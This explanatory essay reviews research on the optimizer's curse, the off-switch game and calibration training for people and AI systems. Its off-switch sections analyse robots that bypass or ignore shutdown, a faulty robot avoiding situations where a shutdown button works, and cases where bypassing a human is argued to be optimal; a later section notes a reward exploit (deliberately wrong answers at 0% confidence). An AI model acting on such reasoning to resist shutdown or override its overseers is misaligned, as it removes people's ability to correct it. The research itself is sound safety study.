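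| Routes compared | Average error of the best estimate, in standard deviations | Trip the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 minutes |
| 2 | 0.56 | 27.8 minutes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 26.6 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23.8 minutes |
| 30 | 2.04 | 21.8 minutes |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that this happens in general. Let A be the option with the highest estimated value and B the option that is really best. Write e for an estimate and v for a true value. Then

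e_A − v_A ≥ e_A − v_B ≥ e_B − v_B.

The first step holds because B's true value is at least as high as A's, and the second because A has the higher estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last term is zero on average. The first term, which is the agent's disappointment, therefore can't be negative on average.

Three equal options are the worst case. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are three apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, an error that the authors fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).)

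The curse is more serious for an agent whose model is much less accurate in some situations than in others. Suppose the agent compares ten familiar plans and ten unfamiliar ones, all equally good, and its errors are five times as large for the unfamiliar plans. An unfamiliar plan will have the highest estimate about 99% of the time. Searching for the best prediction therefore leads the agent to the plans its model predicts least accurately, even though it isn't designed to favor novelty. Researchers who build such agents call this model exploitation.

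Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If routes differ from one another about as much as the robot's estimates differ from the truth, the robot should move every estimate halfway to the average for all routes. Its expectations will then be right on average, even for the route it picks. But Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the probabilities this calculation needs. In the first example the routes did not differ at all, so a robot that moved its estimates only halfway would still expect 28.3 minutes.

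### Checking a model against its own data

If the robot has overrated a route, it can find out by driving it again. It needs new trips because its earlier measurements will agree with the estimate it made from them. Like the customers who gave up on a good café after an unlucky lunch, it learns nothing about the routes it has underrated and therefore avoids.

A long record of accurate predictions may not justify much confidence in an agent's model if the agent's own choices produced the record. Imagine a warehouse robot that predicts whether its path will be clear. It takes the left aisle on 98% of trips, and its predictions there are right 99% of the time. On the other 2% it takes the right aisle, where its predictions are right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but if someone closes the left aisle, its accuracy will fall to 50%.

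A better model that was right 99% of the time in both aisles would have had almost the same record, so the robot's data barely distinguish the two models. If the robot had chosen aisles at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 75% and the fault would have been obvious. But a robot that seems to be 98% accurate has little apparent reason to run that test, and each wrong prediction may cause a collision.

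### Ensembles and pessimistic planning

One way to detect ignorance is to train several models separately, for instance on different samples of the data, and see where their predictions differ. Such a group of models is an ensemble. Where the data are plentiful, the models should mostly agree. Where there are few data, each fills the gap in its own way. Here are five models' predictions of how much two plans are worth:

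| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 6, 14, 18, 25 | 13 | 2 |

An agent that judges each plan by its average prediction picks the unfamiliar plan. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its lowest prediction, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average, and picks the familiar one. This makes one model's overestimate less likely to decide the choice. But the unfamiliar plan may really be worth 25, and a pessimistic agent may never find out.

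Ensembles fail when all their models share a false assumption. If engineers train every model only on data from dry roads, the models may all predict that a fast route over ice is safe. Their agreement would come from the shared training data and would not be evidence that the route is safe.

Agreement among models can be misleading when they share the same error. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. The models' predictions will have a spread of only about 1, although each is typically wrong by about 3.2. Averaging a hundred of them removes nearly all of the independent part but still leaves a typical error of about 3.

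Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share errors in practice. A company comparing ways to develop an oil field may base every estimate on the same guess about how much oil is there. Shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse because they raise or lower all the estimates together and so do not affect which option ranks highest. But if the guess is too high, the company will overrate the whole project, and comparing the options will not reveal the error.

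### The off-switch game

If an agent can't find its own mistakes, a person may still be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to let her. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

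Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0, and its other choices are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better for the robot because the human knows whether the action would do harm and will stop it if so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

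A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 expects to get 10 whether it acts or defers to a human, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it also thinks the human sometimes errs, it expects to lose by deferring. Choosing not to defer can be right. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula for deferring to a human who errs, under any beliefs the robot might have. Applied to this example, it gives a simple rule. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and r the chance that the human makes the right choice, whichever case is real. Then

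acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

deferring: 10pr − 10(1 − p)(1 − r) = 10(p + r − 1).

The difference is 10(r − p), so a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is more reliable than the robot is confident. With a human who is right 90% of the time, the robot expects the following:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Expected from acting | Expected from deferring | Better choice |
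|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | Act |

If the true chance is 60%, a robot that is 95% sure will act and average 2 points when it could have averaged 5. It calculates that acting gained it half a point.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the off-switch problem in which the robot learns what the human wants from the preferences she expresses. If she is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then it may not defer to her.

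An agent can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received a noisy signal of what the human wanted. The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what Bayes's rule implied. Making them less sure than that gave them more reason to defer to the human but lowered the value they produced, and the loss was steeper when they had more actions to choose from.

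### When the human knows less than the robot

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI system has some code for deleting files. It can see whether the code suits version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

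| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

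In this case, bypassing a perfectly rational human is best for her too, and does not result from overconfidence. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that sees everything the human sees never needs to defer, and they find cases in which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. Deference is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is well calibrated, because it also depends on what the agent and the human each know. An agent that overrates its own information could wrongly conclude that bypassing the human is best for her.

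### Obedience and mistaken beliefs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what its owner wants. If the owner sometimes gives wrong orders, a robot that works out her preferences correctly can serve her better than one that always obeys. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the correct orders.

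This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something its owner cares about. Suppose a robot assumes its owner wants only speed and a low price, but she orders a slower, more expensive dishwasher because it is quiet. No balance of speed and price could justify that order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and buys a faster, cheaper one. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked a relevant feature obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made robots more obedient, and these robots still eventually learned what their owner wanted.

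Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one individually fits its model. If too many don't fit, it keeps obeying. Simulated robots whose models were missing features did better with this check.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such a check can fail. Suppose a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software records both as the same action. The robot will predict her choices perfectly, pass the check and then carry out the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to do so.

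In another of Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. A robot with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever it has learned about the human's wishes or the human tells it. In 5% of games, the robot has the error and the risky action loses 50 points. These losses lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points anyone can win in a game.

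Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If engineers build the robot so that it must obey, the human can steer it towards the safe action and then tell it to shut down. She gets 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, a faulty one will avoid them, and her average is negative again.

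Carey's robots are uncertain about what the human wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but not about the part of their model that is wrong. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should work even if the rest of the system has errors, and proposes a small, separate module that engineers could verify.

### An agent that has finished learning

The robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because it can learn about her wishes from her decision. Once it has learned all it can about them, her decision gives it no new information, so it has no reason to defer. Critics of the uncertainty approach consider this a basic weakness.

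A robot that has correctly learned what a person wants can stop deferring to her with little loss, because it will do what she wants anyway. But an agent with a misspecified model can become certain of something false, as Berk's theorem implies, and will then stop deferring when it most needs correction.

Suppose a man wants to cook more but orders takeaway out of habit on seven of ten evenings. An assistant assumes that people do what they prefer 90% of the time. Each takeaway multiplies the odds that he prefers takeaway by nine, and each home-cooked meal divides them by nine. If the assistant began with even odds, after ten evenings they are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. He then asks it to cancel tonight's order. If the assistant gives this request the same weight as one evening's choice, the odds are still 729 to 1, and it will treat the request as a mistake.

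Most such assumptions can fairly be called misspecified. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the real link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the standard models. They work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the model leads to wrong conclusions, so a model can be false without being harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a person is rational can leave an agent worse informed than if it had learned nothing from them. It also finds that an agent can learn a great deal from irrational behaviour if it models the irrationality correctly.

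The agent may stop deferring before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent had another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch first, then learn and decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of any other way to learn as a third condition on the result, alongside a well-calibrated agent and a human whose decisions are informative enough.

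Uncertainty is still useful despite these objections, because an agent that defers while it is learning gives people time to find its faults. But designers cannot rely on uncertainty to make up for a wrong model of what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds two requirements. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank every pair of outcomes, so it might have no preference between continuing and being shut down. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, as when no amount of finished work could justify resisting shutdown.

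### Agents that keep several hypotheses

Other researchers have designed agents that stay cautious by taking unlikely theories seriously. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that keeps a large set of possible models of the world. It judges each action by the worst result that any of the most probable models predicts, then chooses the action whose worst result is best. This is pessimistic planning with a Bayesian learner instead of an ensemble. A more pessimistic agent also considers less probable models.

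A pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human, and learn from what the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers did not think to forbid it. Both results require the agent's set of models to include the true one.

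*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, gives a way to veto another agent's dangerous actions. The system starts with a set of theories, one of which is true, and updates its belief in each by Bayes's rule. Bad luck can make the evidence point away from the true theory, but rarely by much. The chance that belief in the true theory ever drops below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

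true chance of harm ≤ largest value of (belief in a theory × chance of harm under it) / (δ × initial belief in the true theory).

Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 10% and δ is 5%, so the denominator is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The system now assigns a 1% probability to a theory under which an action has a 20% chance of causing harm. Under every other theory, the action is safe. Averaging over the theories gives only a 0.2% chance of harm, but the formula gives a limit of 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.005 = 40%. The limit is higher because the theory that predicts harm could still be true.

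The guarantee has strict requirements. To keep the limit below 2% in this example, the system would have to block any action with more than a 10% chance of harm under a theory it gave 0.1% belief. It would also need to know roughly how much belief it gave the true theory at the start. If the true theory was never in the set, the guarantee does not hold, and the system may confidently approve a harmful action, just as a learner without the right hypothesis can become sure that a fair coin is biased.

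*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" on similar principles. It would develop theories to explain its observations and use all of them to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty. It would not pursue goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems. The proposal is a research plan, and a working version would have to approximate calculations far too large to carry out exactly.

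### From theorems to deployed systems

The evidence about deference comes from proofs, worked games and simulations that all assume the agent calculates the expected value of each action. A deployed language agent may not do this, and its developers also train it to follow instructions. It might therefore stop when told to even if it were certain that stopping was a mistake, or carry on despite being unsure.

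In the experiments with contracts and inserted sentences, language models were more willing to go ahead after a confident statement, as the theory predicts. But Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, which suggests that some models may give in too easily.

None of these experiments involved a person trying to stop an agent. A direct test would vary the agent's confidence and the overseer's reliability separately, and count how often the agent carried on after being told to stop. If the off-switch game describes real agents, instructions to stop should stop working roughly when the agent's confidence exceeds the overseer's reliability.

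## What makes people and AI systems better calibrated?

In the off-switch game, a robot should defer to a human whose chance of being right is higher than the robot's confidence in its own choice. The robot can apply this rule correctly only if its confidence is accurate. Researchers have tested many ways to make people and AI systems better calibrated. Several reduce overconfidence, but fewer improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

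### Feedback and training

Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, are well calibrated. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether feedback could help other people too. Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, and after each session the researchers showed them how their confidence compared with their results. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and almost all of the learning followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others.

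Such fast learning suggests that people mostly learned to state lower numbers. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this kind of feedback with teaching people about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each was to come from the later of two periods. Some students then saw a graph of their own calibration and received advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third group had no training. All of them then judged new slides:

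| Measure | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence on easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Accuracy on hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Accuracy on easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

Calibration feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. On the easy slides, where they had been only a little overconfident, it made them slightly underconfident.

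The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, but it also raised the students' average confidence on them by about 15 points, while their accuracy rose by 14. On the easy slides, confidence rose by about 14 points and accuracy by 7, so knowing more about art made the students more overconfident.

Short training may also help outside the laboratory. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores, even though the training was not about football. The study was exploratory and compared matched students, so unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the benefit.

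Feedback on individual answers can show people which clues to trust, as well as lower their confidence. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they had picked the human text. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback until the end.

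People with and without feedback were about equally confident on average. But those without feedback made the most mistakes on the pairs they were surest about, getting fewer than half of them right. Many seem to have assumed that human writing is easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were about eight times higher when the text they found more readable was the human one. With feedback, the odds were only about three times higher, which suggests that people had learned to rely less on readability.

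The feedback clearly stopped high confidence from being a sign of error, but it may not have made confidence a good sign of accuracy. In the feedback group, the link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for readability, writing style and other factors.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments give people months or years of scored practice. In one that began in 2011 with funding from a US intelligence research agency, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability and some to teams that shared information. They reported in 2014 that training and teamwork each improved calibration and discrimination.

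Over three years, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point. Even the untrained forecasters were much less overconfident than people in the classic quiz experiments. The random assignment makes the benefits of training and teamwork convincing, but the low overall overconfidence may not carry over to ordinary work. Tournaments may attract unusually careful people, and the organisers wrote questions that would have a clear answer by a set date, whereas people at work choose their own questions and rarely keep score.

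### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People can also question a belief before they know the outcome. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people answer ten quiz questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each of the two possible answers. These are the results for 68 people:

| Measure | Usual way | After listing reasons |
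|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

More than half of the drop in overconfidence came from more correct answers, though the rise in accuracy, taken alone, could be due to chance. Discrimination also appeared to improve, but the change was not statistically significant. People always listed reasons in the second half of the session, so practice could also explain the improvement.

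A second experiment with 200 people found no sign of a practice effect. This time they chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. Writing a reason for their answer changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it significantly improved calibration, although the fall in overconfidence, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, could be due to chance. Writing one of each had no clear effect. Contrary reasons were also hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 people asked for them wrote mostly supporting reasons instead.

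In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar instruction on people with strong views about the death penalty. Participants read one study that supported their view and one that opposed it. They still judged the supportive study more favourably when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The experiment measured bias in weighing evidence, so it does not show how well calibrated people became.

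Asking people for too many contrary reasons can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. Struggling to find ten apparently persuaded them that there were few alternatives.

A premortem applies the same idea to plans. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has failed and lists the reasons why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, cites research from 1989 in which people produced about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had already happened, though the extra reasons were not necessarily better. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did. Nobody carried out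 the plan, so the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A better test would be to run premortems on many real projects, some likely to succeed and some likely to fail, and see whether confidence fell further for the ones that failed.

Diagnostic checklists have had mixed results. Taro Shimizu and colleagues found in 2013 that a list of possible diseases helped medical students diagnose difficult cases, while a general checklist of reminders about how to think did not. Juliane Kämmer and colleagues reported in 2021 that a list of possible diseases helped when it included the right diagnosis but could do slight harm when it didn't. If the list leaves out the patient's disease, working through it carefully could make a doctor more certain of a wrong answer.

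### Rewarding honest confidence

The ordinary RLVR reward ignores the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence q, then

reward = z − (q − z)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

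The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the honest probability earns the most. Here are the average rewards for an answer that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not encourage this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, doing so earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average.

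Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

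| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty, which lowered the ordinarily trained model's calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained with the new reward still had a large calibration error, 0.21, on other question sets. On unfamiliar questions, it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

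The improvement in discrimination may not transfer reliably. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same model with the same reward on mathematics and tested it on reasoning and factual questions. Calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, a result close to the earlier one. But AUROC was only 0.54, compared with 0.50, and accuracy was slightly lower. On these questions, the reward had mostly made the model less confident. The AUROC gain was larger for a newer model, Qwen3-8B (0.66, compared with 0.55).

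Lee and Lee also tried a version of the reward that accounts for the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This version lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on the unfamiliar questions to 0.16 but left AUROC at 0.54.

### Rewarding forecasts during a task

An agent needs to predict the result of a whole task, not just whether one answer is right. In October 2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applied a similar reward to an agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, that did household chores in a text game. The agent attempted each training task six times and stated its chance of success at every step. The reward depended on how well each forecast matched the outcome of that attempt.

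Four versions of the reward cut calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, though the agent still succeeded in only about 20% of its attempts. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Before training, it put its chance of success at 47.5% on average. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its forecasts would not have distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

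The trained agent did discriminate better, with its AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Within a task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. An agent like this could hand a hard task to a person at the start, but it could not reliably tell when to abandon an attempt that was going wrong.

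The result was more encouraging in a second text game, where the agent became better at telling apart attempts at the same task during the first three steps, though this advantage disappeared over the attempt as a whole. Both results come from a small model, and larger models may learn more from the same reward.

### Rescaling confidence afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T:

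ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) / T.

With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 60% becomes 55%. Developers choose the T that works best on a set of answers they have already checked.

Rescaling confidence cannot improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because it keeps the answers in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled agents' confidence on graduate-level science questions, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.14, but AUROC, a measure of discrimination, stayed at 0.61. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error only fell from 0.69 to 0.44. This may be because temperature scaling moves confidence towards 50% but never past it, so an agent that is usually wrong but more than 50% sure stays overconfident.

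A formula that used 48 features of the agent's whole run, such as how its word probabilities changed from step to step, did better. On the science questions, it lowered calibration error to 0.10 and raised AUROC to 0.71. Unlike rescaling a single number, adding information about the run can improve discrimination.

Rescaling also works reliably only if the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is 90% confident and right 75% of the time on the checked answers, so its developers choose T = 2. If it is still 90% confident on harder questions but gets only half of them right, the corrected 75% is 25 points too high. On easier questions that it gets right 95% of the time, 75% is 20 points too low. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers in 2019 and found that temperature scaling worked well on familiar kinds of images but much less well as the images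 became more distorted.

More complex corrections can fail in the same way. Lee and Lee trained a separate program to estimate whether their model's answers were right. The program's AUROC was 0.72 on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, but 0.51 on other subjects, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### When outcomes are scarce

Feedback for people and calibration rewards for models both depend on outcomes that can show that a forecast was wrong. People can list reasons against their own answers without knowing the outcome, but researchers needed the right answers to test whether this improved people's calibration.

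Outcome data is scarcest for rare failures and long tasks. By the rule of three, an agent must complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000. One agent could finish them in about ten days if each task takes five minutes, but would need about 58 years if each takes a week. Running many copies at once saves time, but someone still has to pay for the runs and check the results. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple formula partly because checked agent runs are expensive to collect.

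The Brier penalty is also weak for rare failures. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success but states 99.9%, so it understates its risk of failure tenfold. This adds only 0.009² = 0.000081 to its average penalty. Stating 90% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.09, about 1,100 times as much. Training will therefore do far more to correct the second mistake, even if the first could lead to a disaster. The logarithmic score narrows the ratio to about 22, but when it is added directly to the correctness reward, a deliberately wrong answer can earn a higher expected reward than the agent's best answer.

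### The cost of too little confidence

Some remedies, such as asking AI reviewers to look for bugs, mainly lower confidence. This helps an overconfident person or model but harms one that is already well calibrated. In the contract experiment, a contract with a 70% chance of success was worth 40 cents on average. If a remedy lowered the agent's forecast to 45%, the agent would decline the contract and miss that gain.

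Underconfidence is also harder to discover, because an agent learns nothing from the contracts it declines. Doctors face a similar problem when they order more tests than they need, because a test that comes back normal can still look like a sensible precaution.

When failure would lose much more than success would gain, an agent should require a higher chance of success before acting, rather than lower every forecast. If success earns one dollar and failure costs nine, it should act only when its chance of success is above 90%. An honest agent would decline the 70% contract and accept one with a 95% chance, which is worth 50 cents on average. An agent that took 25 points off every forecast would decline both.
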